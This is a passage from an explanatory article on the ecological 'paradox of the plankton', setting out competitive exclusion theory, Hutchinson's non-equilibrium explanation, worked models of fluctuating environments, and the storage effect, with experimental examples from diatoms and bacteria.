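# The paradox of the plankton and coexistence outside equilibrium

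## Competitive exclusion and the puzzle of the plankton

The paradox of the plankton is the problem in ecology of how so many species can live on the same few resources. Phytoplankton are microscopic organisms that drift in the sunlit water of lakes and seas and live by photosynthesis. They all need much the same things, yet a small volume of water often holds dozens of species. The mathematical theory of competition predicts that only one should survive. The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson of Yale University presented the problem at a symposium in December 1960 and published his paper on it in 1961. The theory assumes that a lake reaches equilibrium, the state in which population sizes and resource levels no longer change. Ecologists have since proposed many answers, most of them based on the possibility that lakes never reach equilibrium.

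### What phytoplankton live on

Most phytoplankton get their energy from light and build their cells from dissolved inorganic substances. *The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) lists the substances that laboratory cultures had shown they need: carbon dioxide, compounds of nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur, and fourteen other elements, from sodium and iron to molybdenum and vanadium, most of them in small concentrations. Silicon is on the list because diatoms, one of the largest groups, make their cell walls from it. Some species also need vitamins from the water (thiamin, biotin or members of the B12 family).

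An alga needs some twenty substances, but a population in a given lake in a given month may compete for only two or three. The ecologist Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, defined a resource as a factor that a population consumes and that raises the population's growth as it becomes more available, at least over some range. Phosphate is a resource in this sense, but temperature is not, because it affects growth without being consumed. Tilman called two resources essential when neither can replace the other, as with nitrogen and phosphorus. From experiments on algae with vitamin B12 and phosphate, and with phosphate and nitrate, he concluded that the growth rate depends on whichever of two essential resources is scarcer relative to need, and that more of the other makes no difference. Ecologists call a resource whose shortage holds back growth a limiting resource.

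### Two populations that hold each other back

The oldest equations for competition come from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked separately in the 1920s. For two species with population densities N₁ and N₂ they read:

dN₁/dt = N₁ (a₁ − b₁₁N₁ − b₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = N₂ (a₂ − b₂₁N₁ − b₂₂N₂)

The left side is the rate at which a population changes, and the term in brackets is its growth rate per individual. This rate equals a in empty water and falls with crowding. Each individual of species 1 lowers species 1's per-individual growth rate by b₁₁, and each individual of species 2 lowers it by b₁₂.

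Suppose species 1 lives alone. It levels off at N₁ = a₁/b₁₁. Now add a few individuals of species 2, so few that they do not yet crowd each other. Their growth per individual is a₂ − b₂₁a₁/b₁₁, and they increase if this is positive. The same calculation with the roles exchanged gives the condition under which species 1 increases when it is the rare one. Both hold together when

b₂₁/b₁₁ < a₂/a₁ < b₂₂/b₁₂

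This is stable coexistence, in which each species tends to recover when it becomes rare. If only one species can recover, it excludes the other. If neither can, the species that starts far enough ahead excludes the other. There is room between the outer ratios only if b₁₁b₂₂ is larger than b₁₂b₂₁, which roughly means that each species must limit its own growth more than its competitor's.

Tilman objected to these equations because they don't explain why a coefficient has one value rather than another. When the Russian biologist Georgy Gause estimated the coefficients for two yeasts in 1932, he had to guess at the role of the substances that inhibited them. If crowding is caused by a single shared resource, the coefficients can't vary independently. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) sets out the algebra for a resource that adjusts quickly. Each coefficient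 is the product of the affected species' sensitivity to the resource and the amount of the resource depleted by one individual of the species causing the effect. The products b₁₁b₂₂ and b₁₂b₂₁ are therefore equal, because both contain the same four numbers, and the range of a₂/a₁ that allowed coexistence shrinks to a single value.

### The lowest resource level wins

The same conclusion follows more directly if the resource appears in the equations. Wang and Liu (2018), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, give the short form of the proof. Let R be the amount of free resource, f(R) the growth per individual, which rises with R, and D the rate of loss through death, sinking or outflow:

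dN₁/dt = N₁ (f₁(R) − D₁)

dN₂/dt = N₂ (f₂(R) − D₂)

A population holds steady when its growth equals its loss. For each species, this happens at one particular value of R, called its R*. The water has only one R at a time, so both populations can hold steady together only if their R* values are exactly equal. In the Lotka–Volterra version, this equality corresponds to the single value of a₂/a₁ to which the range shrank.

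When two species differ in R*, the one with the lower R* wins. Its population grows and draws the resource down until the resource reaches that R*. This is less than the other species needs, so the other species declines until it disappears. If the species with the higher R* is established first, it still leaves enough of the resource for the better competitor to increase and replace it. Volterra proved this in 1928 for growth that increases linearly with the resource. Armstrong and McGehee (1980) proved it in *Competitive Exclusion* for any number of species on one non-living resource and for growth curves of any rising shape. The loss of all but one of the species that a single resource limits is called competitive exclusion.

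Two hypothetical algae compete for phosphate, and each loses a fraction D = 0.3 of its population per day. Their growth follows the curve that the biologist Jacques Monod introduced for microbes, f(R) = mR/(K + R), where R is the phosphate concentration, m is the maximum growth rate, and K is the concentration at which growth is half its maximum. Setting f(R) equal to D and solving for R gives R* = KD/(m − D), the concentration at which growth balances loss.

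| | Alga A | Alga B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate m (per day) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Half-saturation constant K (µmol/L) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Growth at 10 µmol/L (per day) | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| R* (µmol/L) | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Alga A grows 50% faster than B in nutrient-rich water, but B still outcompetes it. Once B has drawn the phosphate down to 0.20, A grows at only 0.17 per day against a loss rate of 0.3. When A is established and the phosphate is at 0.43, a few cells of B can increase at a net rate of about 0.11 per day. This ranking depends on the loss rate, because at 0.5 per day both algae have an R* of 1.0, and at higher loss rates A outcompetes B.

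Experiments with real diatoms show the same dependence on conditions. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports how the growth of *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* depended on silicate, and what happened when the two then competed for it at temperatures from 8 to 24 °C. The growth measurements predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20 °C and *Synedra* above, and both predictions held. At 20 °C, the measured silicate needs of the two species did not differ significantly, yet *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. Perhaps a difference too small to measure was enough, but it is equally possible that something other than silicate played a part. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) call the general rule experimentally confirmed, but they also cite a dissenting paper.

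### The limit on the number of species

Two limiting resources can support two species. On a plane with the amount of one resource along each axis, the combinations at which a species' population holds steady form a curve. The curves of two species can cross, and at the crossing both populations stay constant. In culture, *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Cyclotella*, coexisted stably when phosphate limited the growth of one and silicate limited the growth of the other. For a third species to hold steady alongside two others, its curve would have to pass through exactly the same crossing point. In general, n species impose n equations on k resource levels, so if n is larger than k there are more equations than unknowns.

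Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins, who made this argument in 1964, called such a common point infinitely unlikely. Armstrong and McGehee went further and ruled it out as a stable state. An equilibrium that attracts nearby states survives a slight change in the equations. But when a system has more species than limiting factors, an arbitrarily small change can leave it with no equilibrium. A stable equilibrium therefore cannot have more species than limiting factors. A limiting factor here is anything, not only a nutrient, that growth rates depend on and whose level the populations themselves determine.

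This theorem depends on four assumptions. Conditions stay constant, so temperature, light and nutrient supply do not change with the weather or the season. Water mixes so thoroughly that every cell meets the same concentrations. Growth depends only on the shared factors, so no species releases a poison against another, and cells of one species do not grow differently because of their age or stored nutrients. The populations also have unlimited time, because the mathematics describes the state they approach but not how long they take to reach it.

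The biologist Garrett Hardin's example of competitive exclusion also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how slow the process can be. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and explains it with a savings bank that has two depositors. One earns 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their joint funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million from them in proportion to their holdings. The second depositor eventually owns everything, but at those rates the ratio of the first depositor's money to the second's halves only about every 7,000 years. Hardin was thinking of geological time, in which that counts as fast, but Hutchinson reckoned that fewer than half a dozen lakes are more than a million years old.

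### Hutchinson's question

Open water seemed to Hutchinson to come close to meeting the assumptions of competitive exclusion, yet the conclusion fails there. He asked how a number of species can coexist in a "relatively isotropic or unstructured environment" while all competing for the same sorts of materials. Enrichment experiments, in which researchers add nutrients to natural water and watch whether the algae grow more, had shown a striking shortage of nutrients in summer, when competition should therefore be severe.

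Hutchinson looked for differences within the water that might give each species its own place. Light fades with depth, but turbulence carries cells up and down through the upper layer of a lake, so most don't stay at one brightness for long. Chemical conditions at the surface film might favour a few species. The long spiral currents that wind sets up might separate swimming cells from drifting ones, though only weakly and briefly. None of this seemed to him nearly enough to explain how tens of species coexist in a small volume.

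Hutchinson concluded that the theory was useful even where its prediction failed. Competitive exclusion follows mathematically from a short list of postulates, so if the conclusion is false of a lake, at least one of the biological postulates must be false of that lake too. Because the theory is "analytically true and in a certain sense tautological", as he put it, one can rely on it to find out what has happened. Hardin defended the principle in much the same way and compared it with Newton's first law. No body in the universe moves in a perfectly straight line, but physicists look for the force responsible instead of rejecting the law.

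This position is weak because no observation can count against the principle. If two species persist together, its defender can look for a difference between them and, with enough patience, will find one. Hardin quoted critics who had warned of a "circular process" and accepted the charge, arguing that scientists test whole models and never single laws. Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from the flour beetles that Thomas Park kept for more than a decade. According to Hardin, one of the two species died out in every experiment, though not always the same one. Kang and colleagues count Park's beetles among the violations of the principle, because two species lived on the same flour for more than two years. Both accounts may be right, since one species could still have died out later, but in that case the two years of coexistence are little evidence for or against the principle.

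Hutchinson's method is still good if someone measures the suspected assumption independently and the list of assumptions is complete. The list was not quite complete in 1961. Armstrong and McGehee showed that the early proofs of competitive exclusion for several resources had either assumed that growth increases linearly with the resource or considered only populations that settle to fixed densities. Without these restrictions, many species can persist on a few resources in perfectly constant, well-mixed water, because their numbers keep fluctuating.

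Each proposed answer drops a different assumption of the theorem. Hutchinson's favourite drops constant conditions, because the season changes before the best competitor has replaced the others. Models in which competition produces cycles or chaos keep conditions constant but drop the assumption that populations settle into a steady state. Explanations based on patches and currents drop thorough mixing. Explanations based on evenly matched competitors drop unlimited time, since exclusion takes longer than anyone can observe. Behrenfeld, O'Malley and colleagues (2021), in *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox*, doubt that cells share one pool of nutrients, because the depleted zones around individual cells are separate, and they ask why there are so few species rather than so many. For lakes, Hutchinson also suggested that many species may live mainly on the bottom near the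 shore and enter the open water each year as temporary visitors, which drops the assumption of a self-contained community. Answers that rely on predators, viruses or an exchange of vitamins drop the assumption that growth depends only on the shared nutrients. They keep equilibrium but add limiting factors, so the theorem still holds, with a higher limit on the number of coexisting species.

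## Does a changing environment stop exclusion or only average out?

Twenty years before his 1961 paper on the paradox, Hutchinson proposed at a symposium that phytoplankton are diverse mainly because outside conditions keep changing and competition among them never reaches equilibrium. In the 1961 paper he turned this into a comparison of two times. The exclusion time, t_c, is how long one species needs under constant conditions to replace another almost completely. (In the equations, the losing species approaches zero but never reaches it.) The environmental time, t_e, is how long conditions take to change enough to matter to the competitors, which in a lake usually means a change of season.

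### Three cases

| Relation of the two times | What Hutchinson expected | Organisms he had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| t_c much shorter than t_e | Exclusion is complete before conditions change | Laboratory animals under controlled conditions, and conceivably fast-breeding bacteria where nature is fairly constant |
| t_c about as long as t_e | No equilibrium, and so no exclusion | Most organisms with generations of days or weeks, such as plankton and insects with several generations a year |
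| t_c much longer than t_e | Exclusion in a changing environment, to whose full range each competitor must be adapted | Animals that live for several years, such as birds and mammals |

Birds and mammals live through so many changes of season that the whole cycle becomes their environment, and the species that copes best with it outcompetes the others. Hutchinson thought the scheme also explained why his colleagues disagreed about competitive exclusion. Its defenders were mostly laboratory workers or zoologists who studied vertebrates in the field, while its main critics, such as Andrewartha and Birch, had studied insects in the field, often where people had disturbed the habitat.

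A lake might fall into the middle row because the season can change while one species is still displacing another. In the earlier example of two hypothetical algae that compete for phosphate, the better competitor gains on the other by 0.11 to 0.13 per day. At that rate, the ratio between them changes a thousandfold in about two months and a billionfold in a little under six.

There was less direct evidence. MacArthur had calculated how common each species in a community should be at equilibrium if the species divide up a habitat in a certain random way. His formula fitted birds, cone snails and at least one group of mammals. It did not fit the planktonic diatoms of Brændegård Sø, a Danish lake, where the most common species were more common than the formula predicts and all the others were rarer. Hutchinson pointed out that an environment that briefly favours one species after another could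 produce this pattern. He also noted that a patchy habitat could produce it, so the pattern is not enough to show that a changing environment was the cause.

Hutchinson saw one serious difficulty with his own explanation. If the weather controls the competition, a species will sooner or later meet a run of unfavourable conditions and disappear. Yet the sediments of Linsley Pond contain the same dominant diatoms, among them *Stephanodiscus astrea* and *Melosira ambigua*, over centuries or millennia. Hutchinson did not think that repeated reintroduction from outside could account for such regularity. He also calculated that chance alone poses little risk of extinction. A species with one cell per litre, which a microscopist would barely notice, still has a billion cells in the top metre of a lake of one square kilometre. If each cell is as likely to die as to divide, the risk of extinction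 reaches 1 per cent only after about 220 million generations.

That calculation treats each cell's fate as independent of the others'. But a cold spring affects every cell of a species at once, and Hutchinson's explanation depends on this kind of variation. The diatoms' persistence for millennia suggests that something helped them recover when they became rare, and the comparison of t_c with t_e includes no such mechanism.

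### How the shared shortage cancels

Hutchinson's argument for the middle case was verbal. Peter Chesson and Nancy Huntly, two American ecologists, put arguments of this kind into equations, and the result went against him. Chesson and Huntly (1997), in *The roles of harsh and fluctuating conditions*, considered a broad class of models in which growth is an environmental term minus a competition term that rises in proportion to shortage. Ecologists call these linear-additive models. For two species:

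dN₁/dt = N₁ (E₁(t) − b₁F(t))

dN₂/dt = N₂ (E₂(t) − b₂F(t))

E₁(t) is how fast species 1 would grow at time t without competition. It varies with temperature, light and other conditions that depend on the weather. F(t) is the shortage that both species experience, for example how much they have depleted the phosphate. The constants b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly each species reacts to that shortage.

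The growth rate per individual is the same thing as the rate of change of ln N. Dividing each equation by N and by its own b gives

(1/b₁) d(ln N₁)/dt = E₁(t)/b₁ − F(t)

(1/b₂) d(ln N₂)/dt = E₂(t)/b₂ − F(t)

Now subtract the lower line from the upper one. F(t) appears in both with the same weight, so it cancels:

d/dt [ln N₁/b₁ − ln N₂/b₂] = E₁(t)/b₁ − E₂(t)/b₂

The quantity in square brackets is the scaled difference of log abundances. After a time T it equals its starting value plus T times the difference between the averages of E₁/b₁ and E₂/b₂ over that time. If the long-run averages differ, the scaled difference grows without limit. Finite resources keep both populations finite, so the one with the lower average must shrink exponentially towards zero.

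E/b is the level of shortage at which the species holds steady. If growth rises in proportion to a resource, E/b is the total supply minus R*, the resource level at which growth balances loss. So the old rule that the species with the lowest R* wins still holds in a fluctuating environment, if R* is replaced by its average.

The time t_e does not appear in the result. Conditions may change every hour or every ten years, and only their average affects who wins. Abundances don't appear on the right-hand side either, which means that a species gains nothing by being rare. The ecologist's usual test for stable coexistence makes this plainer. It uses the invasion growth rate, the long-run average growth rate of a species when it is rare and its competitor is established. Suppose species 2 is established. Its numbers fluctuate but have no trend, so its average growth is zero, and the average of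 F must equal the average of E₂/b₂. The rare species 1 then grows on average at

b₁ × (average of E₁/b₁ − average of E₂/b₂)

When species 2 is the rare one, it grows at b₂ times the same difference, with the opposite sign. One of the two rates is therefore positive and the other negative, however the weather varies, but stable coexistence requires both to be positive.

### Weaker competition does not buy time

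Chesson and Huntly argued that storms, frosts and other harsh conditions help both species by lowering F but also harm them by lowering E. Many ecologists had considered only the benefit, reasoning that harsh conditions keep populations small, that small populations compete less, and that exclusion therefore slows down or stops.

Suppose b₁ = b₂ = 1, E₁ = 0.5 and E₂ = 0.4 per day. When species 1 is established alone, F settles at 0.5. If storms then raise each species' death rate by 0.3 per day, E₁ falls to 0.2 and E₂ to 0.1, and F settles at 0.2, so competition is 60 per cent weaker. But species 2 still declines at 0.1 per day, the same rate as without storms.

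If the species differ in b, harsh conditions can even reverse the result. Take a slow grower with E = 0.5 and b = 1, and a fast grower with E = 0.8 and b = 2. In calm conditions their values of E/b are 0.5 and 0.4, and the slow grower wins. With the extra loss of 0.3 they are 0.2 and 0.25, and the fast grower wins. The storms have changed the winner without giving the loser any protection. (Exclusion can of course be very slow for other reasons, as in the disturbance model that the ecologist Michael Huston published in 1979.)

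### Two species that take turns

Jeremy Fox, an ecologist who has campaigned against what he calls "zombie ideas" in his field, illustrated the objection with an example in *Is Hutchinson's zombie idea about coexistence not a zombie after all* (Oikos, 2011). If an environment favours one competitor 51 per cent of the time and another 49 per cent, the second eventually disappears, however often the advantage switches between them.

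To estimate how long exclusion takes, let b₁ = b₂ = 1 and let the favoured species outgrow the other by 0.1 per day. Under constant conditions, the natural log of the ratio of their abundances changes by 0.1 each day. The natural log of a billion is 20.7, so the ratio goes from parity to one in a billion in about 207 days. With alternation, a species favoured 51 per cent of the time gains on average 0.1 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.002 per day, so the same change takes about 10,400 days, or 28 years.

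The length of the turns makes no difference to this figure, provided they are regular. The ratio barely moves within turns of 1.02 and 0.98 days and swings about twentyfold each way with turns of 30.6 and 29.4 days, but the net gain is 0.12 every sixty days in both cases. One species is therefore being excluded, even though an observer of the month-long turns would see each species dominate in its own season and might well conclude that the seasons keep both alive.

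The loser takes 28 years to fall to one in a billion only because the two shares are so close. At 60 per cent against 40, it would take under three years. A defender of Hutchinson might say that 28 years is long enough, since few people have counted algae in one lake for that long. But to keep dozens of species in a lake for decades in this way, all of them would need almost exactly the same average, and the diatoms of Linsley Pond would need a far closer match than that. The loser is also not quite extinct at one in a billion. A lake of a billion litres with a million cells per litre would still contain a million of its cells, and it would take about 47 years in total to decline to the last one.

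Real weather changes irregularly, which can speed up exclusion and sometimes eliminate the species with the better odds. Suppose chance decides which species each turn favours, with the same odds of 51 to 49. When turns last a day, this changes little, because the luck averages out long before either species disappears. When turns last thirty days, a few lucky turns in a row are enough to nearly eliminate one species. On average, one species is down to one in a billion after about four years, and in 43 cases out of 100 it is the one that had the better odds.

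| Conditions | Time from parity to one in a billion |
|---|---|
| Same species always ahead by 0.1 per day | 207 days |
| Regular turns of a day or a month, 51% to 49% | about 10,400 days (28 years) |
| Random day-long turns, 51% to 49% | about 10,400 days on average |
| Random month-long turns, 51% to 49% | about 1,460 days on average (4 years) |
| Average advantage of 0.002 per day that rises by 0.0001 each day | about 620 days |

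An exact tie doesn't prevent exclusion either. With a fair coin the averages are equal, but the log of the ratio follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. On average, one species falls to one in a billion after about 118 years with day-long turns and after about four years with month-long turns.

*Fluctuating growth rates link turnover and unevenness in species-rich communities* (2025) shows the same effect for many species at once. Its baseline model gives every species the same long-run average growth rate and the same sensitivity to crowding, and lets the growth rates fluctuate at random. In simulations, the community becomes more and more uneven until one species dominates. The time-averaged growth rates converge, but the accumulated differences between species keep growing. Exclusion takes a long time when the fluctuations are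 small compared with average growth, or when they are much faster than a generation. Slower fluctuations, whose timescale is closer to the exclusion time, bring exclusion sooner, which is nearly the opposite of what Hutchinson's middle case would suggest.

### When the averages themselves move

All of these calculations except the one in the table's last row assume a stationary environment. Chesson (2017), in *AEDT*, defines this as one with the same average, variability and frequency of events over any sufficiently long period. Models with random weather commonly make this assumption. Chesson thinks it is false for real climates, because their fluctuations have no stable frequencies, and even less accurate now that people are changing the climate.

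Directional change is change with a lasting trend, so that the averages themselves move. One might hope that it helps the weaker competitor by never letting the stronger one settle. Chesson and Huntly remarked that a non-stationary environment would probably speed exclusion instead, and the example shows why. Start again with an average advantage of 0.002 per day and let it rise by 0.0001 each day. After T days the log of the ratio has changed by

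0.002 T + 0.00005 T²

and this reaches 20.7 after about 620 days, against 10,400 without the trend. The trend can be quite undramatic. It is the same as if the share of days that favour the leader rose from 51 per cent to 82 per cent over those twenty months.

A trend in the other direction does not preserve coexistence either. If the average advantage falls by 0.0001 each day, it is gone after twenty days. The former favourite then declines at an increasing rate and is down to one in a billion by about day 660. To keep both species, the trend would have to reverse before the loser disappeared, then reverse again in time to save the other, which would make it a slow fluctuation. This conclusion is still only probable, because the size of the effect depends on the trend affecting the two species differently. Warming that raises E₁/b₁ and E₂/b₂ by the same amount leaves the difference between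 them unchanged.

Chesson's paper also weakens the inference that a population that is never at equilibrium will not be excluded. He took a standard model of a single population with crowding, let its growth conditions follow the reconstructed temperatures of the northern hemisphere from the year 200 to 1995, and started it at different dates and densities. Most of the runs were indistinguishable by 1950. The population was never at the equilibrium for the current conditions because it lagged behind them, but the history of the environment still determined its course. A population can therefore be permanently out of equilibrium and still be predictable, and a poor competitor in a linear-additive world would predictably decline.

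### Random noise and several resources

Chesson and Huntly's subtraction works for two species and one shared shortage. Hening and Nguyen (2018), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle in Stochastic Environments*, proved a version for any number of species n and any smaller number of resources m. In their model the growth of species i per individual is

−α_i + b_i1 R₁ + … + b_im R_m

plus white noise, which means random jolts with no memory from one moment to the next. Here α_i is the death rate, R₁ to R_m are the resource levels, and the b's are the species' efficiencies in using them. The resources run out as the populations grow. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one species goes extinct.

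The proof uses the same trick as the subtraction. Because there are more species than resources, one can always find weights c₁ to c_n, not all zero, that make every resource term cancel when one multiplies each species' growth by its weight and adds up. What is left is

(c₁ ln x₁ + … + c_n ln x_n)/T → −[c₁(α₁ + σ₁²/2) + … + c_n(α_n + σ_n²/2)]

as T grows, where x_i is the density of species i and σ_i² is the strength of its noise. The random jolts themselves average out to zero. The right-hand side is a constant, so the weighted sum of logs runs off in one direction at a steady rate. The populations cannot grow without limit, so at least one of them has to fall towards zero. The detailed proof sets aside the exact tie in which the right-hand side happens to be zero.

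Noise affects the result only through σ²/2, which acts like extra mortality because gains and losses multiply. A population that grows by 50 per cent one year and shrinks by 50 per cent the next ends up at 75 per cent of its original size. So noise can change which species wins. Suppose two species with b = 1 compete for one resource and have death rates of 0.20 and 0.25. Without noise, the one with the lower death rate wins. If that species is subject to noise with σ² = 0.16 while the other has none, its effective death rate is 0.28 and it loses. Hening and Nguyen explain this the way Chesson and Huntly explain harsh conditions. Noise leaves more of the resource uneaten on average, but it also raises the death rate, and the extra resource cannot make up for the higher death rate.

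### Bacteria under alternating dilution

Living things may not obey linear models. Abreu, Andersen Woltz and colleagues (2020) tested the averaging claim with soil bacteria in *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*. They grew mixtures of species in 200-microlitre cultures at 25 °C. Every 24 hours they moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium, so the dilution factor effectively set how many cells died that day. They measured the proportions of the species by spreading samples on agar and counting colonies.

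*Pseudomonas veronii* grows slowly and *Pseudomonas putida* grows fast. At a daily dilution factor of 10, the slow species excluded the fast one from every starting mixture. At a factor of 10,000, the fast species always excluded the slow one. The team then alternated between the two factors, expecting either coexistence or the same winner from every mixture. Instead, only one species survived in each culture, and which one depended on the starting proportions.

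They accounted for this with the Lotka–Volterra equations plus a death rate δ that is the same for both species:

growth of species i per individual = r_i (1 − N_i − a_ij N_j) − δ

Here r_i is the maximum growth rate and a_ij is how strongly species j inhibits species i. If the populations fluctuate but stay within bounds, their average growth per individual is zero. Because every term is linear, the average densities then satisfy the same equations as constant densities under the average death rate. The invasion growth rates also depend only on the average of δ. The model therefore predicts that an alternating regime ends in the same state as a constant one with the same average death rate. Dilutions multiply, so the relevant average of the dilution factors is their geometric mean. Alternating between factors of 10 and 100,000 gives the same average death rate as a constant factor of 1,000.

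The prediction held. Under constant dilution, the two *Pseudomonas* species showed the same dependence on starting proportions at intermediate dilution factors, reliably at 100 and in some runs at 1,000. *Enterobacter aerogenes* also loses to *P. veronii* at low dilution and beats it at high dilution, but the two coexist in between. They also coexisted when dilution alternated, and the proportion of *E. aerogenes* fluctuated around its value under the constant average dilution.

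With all three species together at a constant factor of 1,000, *E. aerogenes* always survived, with either *P. veronii* or *P. putida*. Of four starting mixtures, three ended with *P. putida* and one with *P. veronii*. Each mixture reached the same end state when the factor alternated between 10 and 100,000, and alternating between 100 and 10,000 gave the same qualitative outcomes.

When dilution alternated between 100-fold and millionfold, *Pseudomonas citronellolis* should have made up about a fifth of its mixture with *Pseudomonas aurantiaca*, but it disappeared from most replicates. Abreu and colleagues suggest chance extinction, which is plausible after a millionfold dilution, or a takeover by *P. aurantiaca* in the first day. They did not establish which had happened, but neither would contradict the averaging result. The two species coexisted when dilution alternated between 1,000-fold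 and millionfold. The runs also lasted only seven days, which may have been too short for mixtures that started near the dividing line between two outcomes.

The pair of *P. veronii* and *E. aerogenes* is the most relevant to the plankton. Each of the two environments eliminates one species when held constant, but both species survive when the environments alternate. Both also survive under steady dilution at the average rate, so the alternation is not the cause, although a field ecologist who saw the same pattern in a lake would take it for a case of Hutchinson's explanation. Two species can persist at equilibrium here because the medium contains more than one food, and the *Pseudomonas* species prefer citric acid while *E. aerogenes* prefers glucose. Showing that fluctuations cause coexistence requires comparing the changing environment with a constant one at its average, which field observations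 rarely allow.

### Where the average misleads

Abreu and colleagues do not claim that every disturbance averages out. Death by dilution is an unusually simple disturbance, because it removes the same fraction of every species and does not change how they interact. They cite an experiment in which two species of microalgae coexisted stably under a fluctuating temperature, an outcome different from the one at the mean temperature.

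*Rainfall variability promotes coexistence mainly through fluctuating competition* (Journal of Ecology Blog, 2026) describes an experiment in which plants grew for a full season under four simulated rainfall regimes in a greenhouse in Guangdong, China. The researchers used the measurements in a community model to compare constant average rainfall with the four regimes in their historical order. In the model, seven pairs of species coexisted under variable rainfall and two under the constant average. These are projections from one season's growth, and nobody has observed the pairs coexisting for generations. Still, this is the right comparison for testing whether variability matters, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to changes in competition itself.

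Chesson and Huntly's derivation has this gap because F cancels only when the ratio of b₁ to b₂ stays constant. Hening and Nguyen prove the corresponding result for an environment that jumps at random between a few states. If one set of weights makes the resource terms cancel in all the states, at least one species goes extinct, again apart from an exact tie. If no such set exists, coexistence becomes possible even though growth is still linear in the resource. The objection also doesn't apply to Christopher Klausmeier's switching model, with which he defended Hutchinson against Fox, because a change of state in that model alters how fast each species takes up the shared resource.

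In one of Hening and Nguyen's examples, two species compete for one resource with a supply of 2 units. Species 1 has a death rate of 0.66 and always grows by 1 per unit of resource, so its R* stays at 0.66. Species 2 has a death rate of 1. It grows by 1 per unit of resource in long spells, which last one unit of time on average, and by 5 in short spells, which last 0.2 units on average. Its R* is therefore 1 in the long spells and 0.2 in the short ones.

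When species 1 is established, it holds the resource at 0.66 throughout. A small population of species 2 then shrinks at a rate of 0.34 in the long spells, which make up five sixths of the time, and grows at 2.3 in the short ones, so its average growth rate is 0.1. When species 2 is established instead, the resource rises towards 1 in the long spells, falls towards 0.2 in the short ones, and averages about 0.80. Species 1 needs only 0.66, so a small population of it also grows, at an average rate of about 0.14. Both invasion growth rates are positive, so the species coexist.

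In this example the pace of change matters, as Hutchinson believed. If the environment switched extremely fast, the resource would have no time to rise and fall. Species 2 would hold it at 0.6, the level set by its average efficiency, and species 1 would die out.

Their other example goes against Hutchinson's explanation as well as the averaging rule. Species 1 has the lower R* in both states of the environment (3 against 3.5 in one, 0.1 against 0.2 in the other), so it would exclude species 2 in either. The environment therefore never favours species 2 in Hutchinson's sense, yet both species persist under random switching. Averaging the death rates and the efficiencies gives an R* of about 2.17 for species 1 and 2.03 for species 2, so species 2 would win if switching were very fast. The invasion growth rates in the coexisting case are only about 0.005, so a rare species would recover slowly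 and could be lost by chance.

Noronha and Kaneko (2026), in *A loser in both environments can survive by switching between them*, found that a predator can be rescued in a similar way. In one environment, its prey levels off at a density of 1 and the predator needs 1.1 to survive. In the other, the prey levels off at 2 and the predator needs 2.1, so the predator would die out in either environment alone. But just after a switch from the richer environment to the poorer one, the prey is still close to 2 while the predator needs only 1.1, so the predator increases for a while. If the environment switches at least every 1.4 units of time, these gains outweigh the losses and the predator persists. Random switching has to be about twice as fast, because the predator loses more during a long spell in the wrong environment than it gains during a long spell in the right one. Noronha and Kaneko know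 of no explicit experimental evidence for such a rescue.

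## Fluctuations that give each species its own good times

A shortage that two species share cancels out only if it affects them in a fixed ratio. When that ratio changes, fluctuations can favour whichever species is rare. Ecologists know two main ways this happens. In the storage effect, species do well at different times and lose less in bad times than they gain in good ones. In relative nonlinearity, the species' responses to a fluctuating resource differ in curvature.

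### Can a rare species recover?

The test for both is again the invasion growth rate, a species' average growth when it is rare. To calculate it, modelers take the species out of a model community and run the model until the others settle into their usual fluctuations. They then add a few individuals of the missing species, too few to affect the others, and average their growth over a representative run of conditions. Two competing species can both pass this test even if neither population is ever at equilibrium.

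Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, explain how Chesson and his successors break down the rare species' growth rate. The established species' long-run average growth rate is zero, so subtracting it leaves the value unchanged but turns it into a comparison between the two species. In well-mixed water, this comparison is the sum of four parts: the direct effect of the environment, the effect of the average level of shortage, relative nonlinearity and the storage effect. The direct effect of the environment helps the same species whether it is rare or common, so it cannot make two species coexist, which is the averaging result again. The average level of shortage accounts for coexistence at equilibrium, as when two diatoms run short of different nutrients. Only relative nonlinearity and the storage effect need fluctuations.

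### The storage effect

Chesson and Robert Warner introduced the storage effect to ecology in 1981. Their best-known example is a model of fish that compete for places on a reef. Suppose two species hold all the places. Each year a tenth of each species' adults die and drifting larvae fill the gaps at random, so each species gets gaps in proportion to its number of larvae. In half of the years an adult of species 1 produces four times as many larvae as an adult of species 2, and in the other half the ratio is reversed.

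When species 2 is rare, almost all the larvae belong to species 1. They fill the gaps whether they are many or few, so each adult of species 1 replaces itself exactly (0.9 + 0.1 = 1). An adult of species 2 leaves 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 adults after a good year and 0.9 + 0.1 × ¼ = 0.925 after a bad one. One good and one bad year together multiply its numbers by 1.20, which is growth of nearly 10 per cent a year. The model is symmetrical, so species 1 does equally well when it is rare. A rare species increases as long as at least 23 per cent of years favour it, whereas in the linear-additive model even a 49 per cent share leads to extinction.

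This result depends on three conditions:

- The species respond differently to the environment, so one species' good year is the other's bad year.
- Competition rises when an established species' own conditions are good. Its many larvae then compete with each other for the same few gaps, and it gains nothing. The rare species has its good years when the established species has few larvae.
- Bad periods cost less than good ones gain. On the reef this is because most adults survive a year in which no larva settles. Dormant seeds do the same for annual plants, and resting stages in the sediment do it for some plankton.

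If all the fish died after one year, the rare species would quadruple in good years and fall to a quarter in bad ones, so a good year and a bad year would cancel out.

For two species that differ only in their responses to the environment, Johnson and Hastings's general formula for the storage effect's contribution to growth when rare reduces to

ΔI = ζ × [Cov(E_i, C) − Cov(E_r, C)]

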